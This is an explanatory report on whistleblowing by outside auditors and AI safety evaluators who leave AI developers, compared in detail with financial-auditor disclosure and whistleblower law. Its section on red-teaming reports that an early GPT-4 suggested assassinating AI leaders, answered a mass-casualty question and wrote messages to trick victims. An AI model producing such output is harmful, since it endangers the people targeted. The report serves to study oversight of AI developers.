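# Whistleblowing by outside auditors and safety evaluators who leave an AI developer

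## Who reviews AI developers from outside, and how they come to leave

Companies that build advanced AI models let outsiders examine them, and sometimes the safety practices behind them. These reviewers include accounting firms, research nonprofits, consultancies, individual scientists and government institutes. Most work under a contract the developer wrote, and many see material the public does not, such as unreleased models and internal test results. A reviewer may stop working with a developer while still concerned about something it found. Whistleblowing here means reporting that concern to a regulator, a legislator or the public.

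Little of this review is compulsory. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for AI audits, after seven years at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that nobody forces the companies to work with third-party experts. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to have a yearly independent audit (METR, 2026).

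The terms "audit" and "evaluation" are often confused. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which is narrower, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to give assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. By that definition, most of today's outside reviewers are evaluators rather than auditors.

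### The kinds of reviewer

A statutory auditor carries out an examination that the law requires, which for now means an audit of financial accounts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1* on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. US securities law requires such a filing to include accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. The company chooses and pays the firm, which examines ledgers, contracts and financial controls but does not test whether Claude would help someone make a weapon.

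No licensed profession yet does the equivalent job for safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observe that the large accounting firms can check an organisation against a written framework, while the specialised laboratories can test models but do not attest to compliance. The Malackowskis co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have an interest in describing a gap. Brundage and colleagues also see this gap and call for an accreditation programme.

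The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI models can do without human help. Developers choose whether to invite it in. Companies have given it free computing credits and non-public access. OpenAI offers some form of payment to every outside assessor. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some decline the payment, and no payment depends on the result. METR's access has varied widely. When its staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before release, they had several early versions but could not train the model further and never had the version that OpenAI deployed. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access close to that of the company's own risk assessors.

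Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is a commercial evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a plan for Faculty to evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them as an adversary might, and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic chose both Faculty and METR, and said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access. Commercial evaluators depend on fees, and the developers whose models they test are their natural customers.

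Contracted testers are individuals, such as Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester. He was one of about 50 academics and experts OpenAI hired as a "red team" to attack GPT-4 and look for dangerous behaviour. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), White used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. A tester in this position sees the model and whatever the developer chooses to explain about it, which may be very little.

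The last kind of outside reviewer is the government institute, which in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers do not choose the institute or pay it. The government allots it $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But the companies share details of their models voluntarily, so they control much of what it sees. Some government institutes have had deeper access than most private evaluators get, including internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Public funding has not kept CAISSI stable. It lost one director within days of his hiring in April 2026 and the next within months, and it stopped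 publishing its research.

In every private kind of review, the developer selects the reviewer and can decide how much to show. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual contracts as custom and confidential, with terms that regulators and the public rarely see. They also note that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

### Four ways to leave, and what the reviewer takes along

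A reviewer resigns when it quits work that it could have continued, perhaps because the developer refuses to hand over a document. A developer dismisses a reviewer by ending the engagement early. Non-renewal means that an agreed term runs out and no new one follows. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November 2026 to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Unless the two sides extend it, that engagement will end even if nobody has complained. A developer can also withdraw access without ending the contract, for example by closing the reviewer's accounts or by inviting it to test one model but not the next.

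Non-renewal is probably the hardest of these to challenge. A developer needs no reason for it, so a reviewer who suspects punishment for an unwelcome finding has little evidence. Outsiders may not notice that a reviewer has left. When a listed company changes its financial auditor, it makes a public filing, but there is no standard notice for AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, sometimes omit the evaluators' names, which makes a departure even harder for the public to notice.

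A reviewer that leaves keeps its findings but can no longer check them. It cannot rerun a test, ask an engineer what a strange result meant or see whether the developer has since fixed the fault. This loss is serious in AI because the systems under review keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The developer can always reply that the model is different now, and the reviewer may be unable to show otherwise.

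The confidentiality agreement still binds the tester after its access ends. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes what the tester learns about the company, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester under such a contract could not freely say what it found or explain which clause prevents it from doing so. In one of the excerpts, the obligation ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Developers may release several generations of models before the tester can speak about the one it tested.

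### Protection, duty and publication right

Three legal devices, often confused with one another, affect what a departing reviewer can do. A whistleblower protection lets a person make certain reports and forbids others from punishing them for it. A disclosure duty requires someone to report a finding to a named body. A publication right is a contract term that lets the reviewer publish without the developer's approval.

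Suppose a developer pays a toxicologist to test an unreleased model. She finds that it gives workable instructions for a poison, tells the developer and loses her contract. If she has only a protection, she may tell the regulator named in the statute, and she has a legal claim if the developer retaliates against her for doing so. She is also free to stay silent, but posting the finding online would still breach her agreement. If she has only a duty, she must file a report, but no law stops the developer from refusing to work with her again because she filed it. If she has only a publication right, she can post the finding immediately, but no official has to read it, and she has no remedy under whistleblower law if the developer retaliates.

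An outside evaluator may work under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the laboratory what she finds. METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude in these terms and added that nobody should regard it as an audit.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a proposed US federal law. According to *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, the bill would protect employees who report on the basis of a reasonable belief to a supervisor with authority to act, a regulator or Congress. That part of the bill does not require employees who hold such a belief to report it.

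Whether a reviewer "must" report or only "may" report can determine whether the contract allows it. One of OpenAI's published excerpts permits disclosures "required by law or court order", provided that the reviewer tries to limit them and lets the company take part in the proceeding. Read literally, this exception covers reports that the law requires but not those it merely allows. To make a report of the second kind, a reviewer would need a statute that overrides the contract.

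### The search for known cases

Searches of the web, the news and published collections of whistleblower cases turn up no public case of an outside AI reviewer resigning, or being dismissed by a developer, and then taking safety findings to a regulator. Such searches are not exhaustive, and they would miss a confidential tip to an agency.

AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* draws on more than 70 cases and has published 22 of them. Six of the whistleblowers in the published cases are named, including Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Timnit Gebru of Google and Frances Haugen of Facebook, and all six worked for the companies they spoke about. The other 16 are anonymous, so a contractor could be among them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) covers AI developers company by company up to November 2025 and lists former managers, employees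 and unnamed insiders, but no outside evaluator.

The nearest case is Nathan Labenz, a member of the GPT-4 red team, who told his story after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The account is his alone. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz writes that he got access to the model as a customer in August 2022, asked to join the safety review, and then tested GPT-4 unpaid for two months, working 80 hours a week. He estimates that the team had about 30 people, half of them active, fewer than the 50 reported by the Financial Times. The early model did whatever a user asked. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it named leaders in the field and suggested assassinating them. A later version, which OpenAI expected to refuse such requests, still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

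Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company did not have the model under control. When he asked whether any conditions had to be met before release, staff would not tell him. On the advice of friends in AI safety research, he then went to a member of OpenAI's board, who had never used GPT-4. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed him from the project for talking to people outside it. After staff warned her not to trust him, the board member thanked him and said she would take the matter from there. He thought about approaching a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. He was reassured a few weeks later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model and better safeguards than he had seen.

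Labenz was dismissed because of his report, which went to a director of the company and never reached a public authority. The board was the only body that could overrule the managers, but it had less information about the model than he did.

Contract workers who rate AI answers have gone to public authorities, though mainly about their treatment as workers. Google uses contractors to employ these "raters", who judge the answers of its search engine and chatbots. In 2023 one contractor, Appen, fired several raters after they spoke publicly about poor conditions, according to the Alphabet Workers Union, which filed labour charges against Google and Appen as joint employers. The union says one of the raters, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to a Senate hearing on AI rules. His letter comes closest to a safety report because it linked working conditions to unchecked disinformation. HR Grapevine (2025) reports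 that Ricardo Levario, who worked for another contractor, GlobalLogic, says he lost his job days after filing a whistleblower complaint. His dispute also grew out of pay, conditions and a union campaign.

### What an employee can lose, and what an organisation can lose

An employee who reports a developer risks a salary, a career and often shares in the company. Labour law recognises these losses and can sometimes reverse them. The Appen raters got their jobs back with back pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *AI and Labor*. But when Levario and others complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for such disputes, the agency could do little for them, in The Nation's view.

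An outside organisation can lose its contract, the access it needs to do its work, and future clients, who may wonder what it would say about them. Appen later lost its whole rating contract with Google, to judge by a statement from the Alphabet Workers Union. Whatever Google's reasons were, a firm whose customer has cancelled has no obvious equivalent to an employee's reinstatement. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that falls out with two of them loses much of its potential work. Even a nonprofit that takes no fees has little to evaluate if every developer denies it access.

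The fear of losing access can keep evaluators quiet even when the developer makes no threat. Labenz had a prompt that made GPT-4 write messages to trick a victim into giving up information, and it worked on successive versions of the model. He kept this to himself for about a year, partly to avoid teaching criminals and partly, he admits, because he worried about his relationship with OpenAI. He was one unpaid volunteer, and an evaluator with thirty salaries to pay has more reason to worry about losing access.

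Staff at an evaluation firm face a further complication because they work for the firm, not for the developer whose conduct worries them. A developer that wants to punish one of them can complain to the firm, or quietly stop using it, and leave the firm to decide what to do with that employee. A rule that forbids only employers to retaliate would not cover the developer in that case.

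## Finance: what auditors must report when they leave

When a US listed company and its financial auditor part, the company must announce the change within days and ask the auditor to state in writing whether the announcement is accurate. A separate law requires auditors to report certain illegal acts to the government, even if they resign first. These rules are more detailed than those for any other departing reviewer. An AI developer and its evaluator can part more quietly, and several proposals for AI borrow from the rules for auditors.

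### The company's announcement and the auditor's reply

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US listed companies to report important events on Form 8-K, a short public filing. Item 4.01 of the form covers a change of auditor, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules, lists what the company must say about it. The company must file within four business days of the change, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017). *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley, adds that the company cannot delay the news until its annual report, even if that report is due within days.

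The filing must give the date and state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed. Cooley tells companies to use those terms and avoid phrases such as "parted ways". The company must also state whether its board or a board committee approved the decision. If the auditor gave an adverse or qualified opinion in its report for either of the last two years, or expressed doubt there that the company could stay in business, the company must disclose that too.

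The company must also disclose any disagreement from the two most recent years and the months since that the auditor would have mentioned in its report had it not been resolved. This includes disputes that the two sides have already settled. Suppose an auditor objects in March to a sale that the company booked too early. The company gives way in April and dismisses the auditor in June. The accounts are now correct, but the company still has to disclose the disagreement. Without that rule, a company could punish an auditor for winning a dispute and never disclose that the dispute took place.

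Item 304 also covers "reportable events", which need not involve a disagreement between the auditor and the company. One is a warning from the auditor that the company lacks the internal controls needed to produce reliable accounts. Another occurs when the auditor learns something that makes it unable to rely on what managers tell it, or unwilling to be associated with the accounts they prepare.

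The company writes this filing, so the auditor gets a chance to contradict it. The company must give its former auditor a copy by the day it files and ask for a letter, addressed to the SEC, saying whether the auditor agrees. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must file the letter within two days of receiving it and no later than ten business days after filing the Form 8-K. If the auditor refuses to write a letter, the company must disclose the refusal. If the company later amends its account, it needs a new letter.

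The SEC's list does not require a company to explain why it changed auditors. If a company dismisses a firm after a year of private friction that never met the definition of a disagreement, it can report only the dismissal.

US law also limits who can dismiss an auditor. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code makes a company's audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disputes between the auditor and management. The committee is made up of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company. A finance chief who dislikes a finding has to persuade these directors to dismiss the auditor. AI evaluators usually have no such committee between them and the managers whose work they criticise.

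### When the company files nothing

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US listed companies. Its *AS 1310*, in force since December 15, 2025, requires an auditor that has left to write to both the company and the SEC if the company does not report the change on time in a Form 8-K. The auditor has until the end of the fifth business day after it determines that the relationship is over. The standard applies whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed. It also covers a second firm that audited an important subsidiary, if the main auditor's report refers to that firm's report.

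The auditor needs nobody's permission to send this notice, but has to report only that the relationship has ended, in the form the SEC's chief accountant prescribes. AS 1310 does not require the auditor to give a reason.

The idea predates the standard, since *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* (Stachnik, 2003) describes a letter that the accountants' professional body already required its members to send. Stachnik, the SEC's inspector general, was checking whether the agency received and reviewed reports of auditor changes promptly. Such a check matters because a notice protects people only if the regulator reads it.

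### Suspected illegal acts

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies while the auditor is still working for the company and can lead the auditor to resign. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Adopts New Audit Requirements* (1997), one aim was to expose fraud before it caused the losses that lead to lawsuits.

The procedure starts when an auditor finds information suggesting that an illegal act may have occurred. The U.S. Code defines an illegal act as one that violates any law or regulation, so the term covers much more than accounting fraud. The auditor first determines whether the act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows. Most cases can end there, because the company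 investigates and corrects the problem.

The auditor must report to the full board if it concludes that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts (roughly, one large enough to matter to an investor), that senior managers have not taken proper remedial action and the board has not made them do so, and that this failure is likely to justify either a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.

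From that point the deadlines are very short. If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has no copy by then, it must either resign or send its report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. An auditor that resigns must still send the report by Wednesday, so it cannot avoid the duty by resigning.

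Congress paired this duty with immunity from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report that the firm sends to the SEC under these provisions. A client therefore cannot sue for damages over the report, even if it believes its auditor got the facts wrong. The immunity does not cover newspaper interviews, and the SEC can still fine a firm that wilfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure. Section 10A also does not stop the client from dismissing the auditor afterwards; whistleblower law governs reprisals.

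The SEC treats these reports as investigative records, so the public does not see them when they arrive. Under the SEC's rule on submitting them, reproduced by FindLaw, they also do not replace the letter to be filed with the Form 8-K. An auditor that resigns over an illegal act may therefore have to write both a confidential report to the SEC about the act and a public letter about the company's account of the resignation.

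Section 10A already applies to some AI developers, because its definition of an "issuer" includes a company that has filed to sell shares to the public and is waiting for the filing to take effect, such as Anthropic after it filed its Form S-1. But the auditor's duty to report a violation depends on how it affects the company's accounts. If a developer broke a safety law by hiding a test result, and the likely fine was small relative to its revenue, its financial auditor would have to tell the audit committee but could well have no duty to tell the SEC.

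### Britain and the European Union

Sections 519 to 525 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 require an auditor that leaves a "public interest company" to send the company a statement of its reasons. Public interest companies include listed companies, banks and insurers. Accountants still often call this document the statement of circumstances. Auditors of other companies can skip it in some routine cases, such as the end of a normal term. The statement must give details of anything connected with the departure that the auditor believes shareholders or creditors ought to know. An auditor resigning from a public interest company must attach the statement to its notice, or the resignation has no effect.

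A company that receives such details has 14 days to send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts, or to ask a court to block it. The court can block it if it finds the auditor is using the statement to get needless publicity for defamatory claims. If the company does not go to court, the auditor files a copy at Companies House, the public register. The auditor also sends a copy to the body that oversees its audits. An auditor that fails to provide a required statement commits an offence.

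This procedure deals with the main weakness of the American filing by requiring the auditor, rather than the company, to give a reason. But the auditor still decides what shareholders need to know, and a firm worried about a defamation claim or its other clients can phrase its reasons very cautiously.

Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014 requires auditors of public-interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, to report certain information promptly to the competent supervisor, whether or not they leave. They must report information that may lead to a serious breach of the rules governing the company's business, that casts serious doubt on its survival, or that may lead them to refuse an opinion or give an adverse or qualified one. Unlike American auditors under Section 10A, they do not have to wait until the board has failed to act.

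Under Article 12, an auditor who reports in good faith also does not breach any contractual or legal restriction on disclosure. A European auditor whose finding falls under Article 12 therefore does not need to study its contract before reporting, whereas a tester bound by OpenAI's published terms would.

### What the next auditor has to ask

A company that loses its auditor must hire a replacement, and the new firm must speak to the old one before accepting the work. In the United States, another PCAOB standard, AS 2610, imposes this duty. The new auditor asks about management's honesty and about disagreements over accounting or audit procedures. It also asks what the former auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and weak controls, and why the former auditor thinks the change happened.

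Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so the company must authorise its former auditor to answer the new firm's questions. If the company refuses or limits the answers, the new firm must ask why and consider the implications before it takes the job. The former auditor should reply promptly and fully. In unusual circumstances, such as an impending lawsuit, it may limit its answers but must say that it has done so.

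This conversation probably does more than the public filing to make a bare announcement useful. The new auditor is an expert and has a reason to care about the answers, because the new firm will soon have to sign off on the accounts. The former auditor can also be franker in private than in a document that investors and lawyers will read. But the new firm wants the fee, and if it hears something alarming and takes the client anyway, outsiders will not find out.

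### Ernst & Young leaves Supermicro

Super Micro Computer, known as Supermicro, builds servers, many of them for AI. It had faced accounting trouble before. Its audit committee investigated sales and revenue practices in 2017, and several employees resigned the next year. In 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief.

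Supermicro engaged Ernst & Young (EY), one of the largest accounting firms, on March 15, 2023. EY's first audit was to cover the year ending June 30, 2024. EY never finished that audit and issued no report on the company's accounts, according to TipRanks, which cited the later filing.

In late July 2024 EY told Super Micro's audit committee that it had concerns about governance, transparency and internal control over financial reporting. It also warned that the annual report might be late, according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*. The board responded by appointing a new director, the lawyer Susie Giordano, who became the only member of a special committee set up to investigate. On August 27 a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, published its own allegations against the company. On October 2 the special committee gave EY its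 interim findings.

They did not reassure EY, which resigned in a letter dated October 24. EY wrote that new information had left it unable to rely on the representations of either management or the audit committee, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". These phrases, the harshest in the letter, closely follow Item 304's description of a reportable event, so other accountants could tell exactly which kind of problem EY claimed to have.

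Supermicro filed its Form 8-K on October 30, the fourth and last business day allowed. In it, the company disclosed both EY's resignation and its earlier concerns. The company reported that EY had questioned whether it showed "a commitment to integrity and ethical values", according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. Supermicro said it disagreed with EY's decision. Its shares fell by about a third that day.

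Supermicro's lender also reacted. By November 1 it had renegotiated a loan, giving the company more time to produce audited accounts and in return requiring it to keep at least $150 million in unrestricted cash. On November 5 the company announced the special committee's preliminary finding that there was no evidence of fraud or misconduct. In the same announcement, Supermicro (2024), it reported preliminary sales of $5.9 billion to $6.0 billion for the quarter, against an earlier forecast of $6.0 billion to $7.0 billion.

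Supermicro's *Form 8-K* (2024) of December 2 gives the committee's final conclusions. The committee found that the facts it had examined did not support EY's resignation or the conclusions in EY's letter, and it had no substantial concerns about the integrity of senior management or the audit committee. Its lawyers spent more than 9,000 hours on the review and its forensic accountants more than 2,500. They interviewed 68 people and examined 52 sales, including two that EY had picked out, and did not disagree with how the company had recorded any of them. They also looked at 11 exports that EY had noted and saw no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. The company did not expect to restate past accounts.

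But the committee faulted the company for not always promptly telling the audit committee or the auditor about rehiring nine people who had left after the 2017 investigation. In June 2024 the company signed a consulting agreement with its former chief financial officer, who had resigned after that investigation, without telling EY beforehand. The committee held the current chief financial officer primarily responsible for such lapses but found no bad faith. It recommended that the company replace him and appoint a chief accounting officer, a separate compliance chief and a general counsel. Wollman and Ford (2024) reported in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO* that the company cleared its management and sought new financial and legal leadership on the same day.

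The review was thorough, but the company's own board commissioned it and appointed the committee's only member. The committee looked for evidence of misconduct or misstated accounts, whereas EY had to decide whether it could believe what managers told it, because an audit depends on thousands of such statements that nobody can check individually. An auditor can reasonably lose that trust even when no fraud has taken place. Supermicro's next auditor, BDO, approved the overdue accounts in February 2025 but concluded that the company's internal control over financial reporting was ineffective. BDO's findings support the committee on the figures and lend some weight to EY's concern about controls.

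In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, including a senior vice president who sat on the board, with conspiring to break export-control laws. They did not charge the company. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the alleged conduct went against company policies and controls. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that the company dismissed several people after a second internal investigation and maintained that senior management had not known of the illicit deals. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker has since pleaded guilty, while a co-founder of the company denies the charges.

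The indictment does not prove that EY was right. National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026) points out that the 2024 review mostly concerned shipments that may have involved Russia, whereas the criminal case is about servers allegedly sent on to China. The charges also offer little evidence about whether the accounts EY refused to sign were accurate. They do show that the 2024 review's finding of a reasonable export compliance programme offered only limited reassurance.

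EY never published the information that changed its mind. The October filing disclosed that EY no longer trusted management, but not which statement it had stopped believing. EY was unusually frank about why it left, but investors still had to weigh an accusation without specifics against the company's detailed rebuttal.

### How often auditors speak up

Auditors rarely use Section 10A. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had received 29 reports in the little over seven years since the law took effect. That is about four a year from the auditors of thousands of companies, in a period that included the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

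The number of reports has two plausible explanations. Boards may act as soon as an auditor mentions Section 10A, which makes a report unnecessary. Or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusions that trigger the duty. The wording makes this easy, because an auditor must report to the board only if it "concludes" that the illegal act is material and that the company has failed to deal with it. The scandals of those years make it hard to believe that boards were correcting everything in private, though the number of reports alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

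In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Auditors exposed about 10% of them, and employees about 17%. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than auditors did. The economists found that people who expose fraud generally gain little in reputation, and that financial rewards help explain why employees come forward.

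The comparison is somewhat unfair to auditors, because a fraud that an auditor stops before the accounts appear may never become a public case, and the study could not count it. Still, employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, even though for most of the period auditors had legal access to the books and, in some cases, a legal duty to report, which employees usually did not have. This weakens the assumption that a professional with such access and such a duty will be the one to expose a fraud.

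The complaint about Form 8-K is that companies fill it with boilerplate. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, studied auditor changes in the mid-2000s and found that companies had given no reason for roughly 70% of them. Many companies copy their language straight from the regulation. When Supermicro hired EY, its filing, Supermicro (2023), used the terms "disagreement" and "reportable event" with the paragraph numbers attached. Cooley tells companies that they can reuse the same disclosure in later years. Some companies do give frank explanations. Intelligize found another example in 2024, when the small company BorrowMoney.com reported that its auditor had dropped it over doubts about management's integrity connected with an SEC investigation.

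Defenders of the rule reply that even a bare notice prompts questions. An analyst can see that an auditor resigned halfway through an audit, which few firms do over a minor fee dispute. Lenders waiting for audited accounts will ask when they will arrive, and the next auditor must ask what happened. This reply is convincing for a resignation in the middle of an audit, but weaker for an ordinary dismissal, since companies often change auditors to save money or because they have outgrown a small firm. A company that dismisses an auditor for being too strict can file much the same notice as one that found a cheaper firm, provided that the company and the auditor never had a reportable disagreement.

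## Whistleblower law for auditors and contractors before the AI statutes

Reporting duties in finance fall mainly on accounting firms, and Section 10A does not protect an accountant whose own firm fires her for reporting fraud. She needs a whistleblower statute, and until 2025 no American whistleblower statute dealt with AI. Anyone reviewing an AI developer from outside had to make a report qualify under laws written for accounting fraud, trade secrets or air safety. Those laws still govern many of the questions a departing reviewer faces.

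### Sarbanes-Oxley and the staff of contractors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. Section 806 bars listed companies and their contractors from punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The law protects reports to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, but not to the press. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors whom the company had fired for talking to a newspaper about its internal controls.

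An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates under its *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2015). If the department takes more than 180 days to decide, she can go to federal court. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1514A*, an employee who wins can get her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, damages and legal costs. No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot use an earlier agreement to force the claim into private arbitration. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee must prove that her report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer intended to retaliate.

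For more than a decade it was unclear whether section 806 protected a contractor's employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that served its mutual funds. Lawson alleged reprisals after she questioned how the group calculated the funds' expenses. Zang alleged that his employer fired him for objecting to errors in a draft SEC filing. The funds counted as public companies but had few or no employees of their own, as is usual in that industry, so almost anyone who could notice a fraud worked for a contractor.

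A court of appeals ruled that the law protected only employees of public companies. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, decided on March 4, 2014. The majority reasoned that if the law forbids a contractor to retaliate against "an employee", the ordinary meaning is the contractor's own employee. It also relied on the law's purpose. According to Justia's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Court considered fear of retaliation the main reason employees of Enron's contractors had not reported.

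The employers argued that "contractor" meant a consultant hired to carry out dismissals, like George Clooney's character in the film *Up in the Air*. As SCOTUSblog's *Coverage of SOX whistleblower protection is no longer Up in the Air* explains, the Court replied that such a consultant does not decide whom to dismiss. Hiring one would never have shielded a company from liability, so the word would have had no purpose on the employers' reading.

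Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, worried about how far the ruling reached. The section's heading mentions only "Employees of Publicly Traded Companies". She wrote that under the majority's reading, a babysitter could bring a federal case against a Walmart employee who fired her for saying that the family's teenager was committing online fraud. The majority answered that courts could limit "contractor" to lasting relationships, but it did not set the limit because the fund advisers clearly fell within it.

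That unsettled limit matters for AI evaluators because a developer could call a two-week test fleeting, while a firm that reviews a listed developer's models year after year resembles the fund advisers. Before *Lawson*, a Labor Department appeals board had already held in *Spinner v. David Landau & Associates* that the law protected an accountant whose firm did internal audit work for a listed company.

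But the *Lawson* ruling concerned contractors that punish their own staff. If a developer cancels its contract with an evaluation organisation, the organisation has no claim under section 806 because it is not an employee. An unpaid volunteer such as Nathan Labenz would also struggle to qualify for protection.

Section 806 applies to a company only once it has registered its shares under the Securities Exchange Act or has to file regular reports with the SEC. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have been listed for years, so the section already applies to them and their contractors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues noted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025) that many other AI companies were privately held. Anthropic came within section 10A when it filed its Form S-1 in October 2026, but it would have to meet one of the two conditions for section 806 before its employees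 and its contractors' staff were protected for reporting fraud under that section.

### Rewards for tips, and the auditors who cannot claim them

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards for whistleblowers. A person whose original information leads to a successful SEC case with large enough penalties can receive between 10% and 30% of them, and does not have to be an employee of the company involved. The SEC had paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

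Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates and recover double back pay. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this claim to people who have reported to the SEC. An evaluator's employee who is fired for telling only her manager may have a claim under section 806 but has none under Dodd-Frank.

Outside auditors are largely excluded from SEC whistleblower awards. The SEC pays only for information that comes from a person's independent knowledge or analysis. The rule in eCFR's *Other definitions* does not count the knowledge of accounting firm staff who learn of a client's violation during work that securities law requires. It also excludes the knowledge of staff at outside firms hired to do compliance or internal audit work, or to investigate possible violations. eCFR's *Eligibility and forms* separately bars awards to anyone who obtained the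 information by auditing a company's accounts, if reporting it to the SEC as a whistleblower would be contrary to Section 10A. The report must also be voluntary, and the SEC does not treat it as voluntary if the person already had a legal duty to make it to the SEC.

The SEC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2011). It worried that accountants would practise "front running", meaning rushing to claim a reward before their firm had dealt with the finding properly. It also did not want auditors to get a "windfall" for doing their jobs. Critics said such exclusions would shut out the people most likely to know about misconduct. The District of Columbia's bar association pointed out that a junior member of an audit team may be unable to change anything if senior colleagues will not oppose management.

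The SEC therefore allowed exceptions for the people on its list. They can qualify if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

The third exception applies after 120 days. Suppose a compliance consultant tells the client's chief legal officer about a fraud on March 1. From June 29, she can seek an award for reporting it to the SEC. If the circumstances showed that the officer already knew, the 120 days run from the day the consultant learned of the fraud. She may report to the SEC sooner, because the exclusion affects only the award. The separate bar for auditors of accounts has no such list of exceptions.

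Companies and their advisers asked the SEC to exclude other outside consultants from awards, including those who advise on risk, because clients might stop speaking to them candidly. The SEC refused because a wider exclusion would keep too many people with inside knowledge from coming forward. Staff of a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities can therefore probably seek awards, as other consultants can. But if a developer hires the firm to check the developer's compliance with a safety law, the exclusion for compliance work could apply to them. AI evaluators may therefore lose their eligibility for awards as their work becomes more like auditing.

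### Agreements that forbid a report

SEC Rule 21F-17, published in eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits anyone from impeding an individual's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding, although the rule makes an exception for certain information connected with legal representation.

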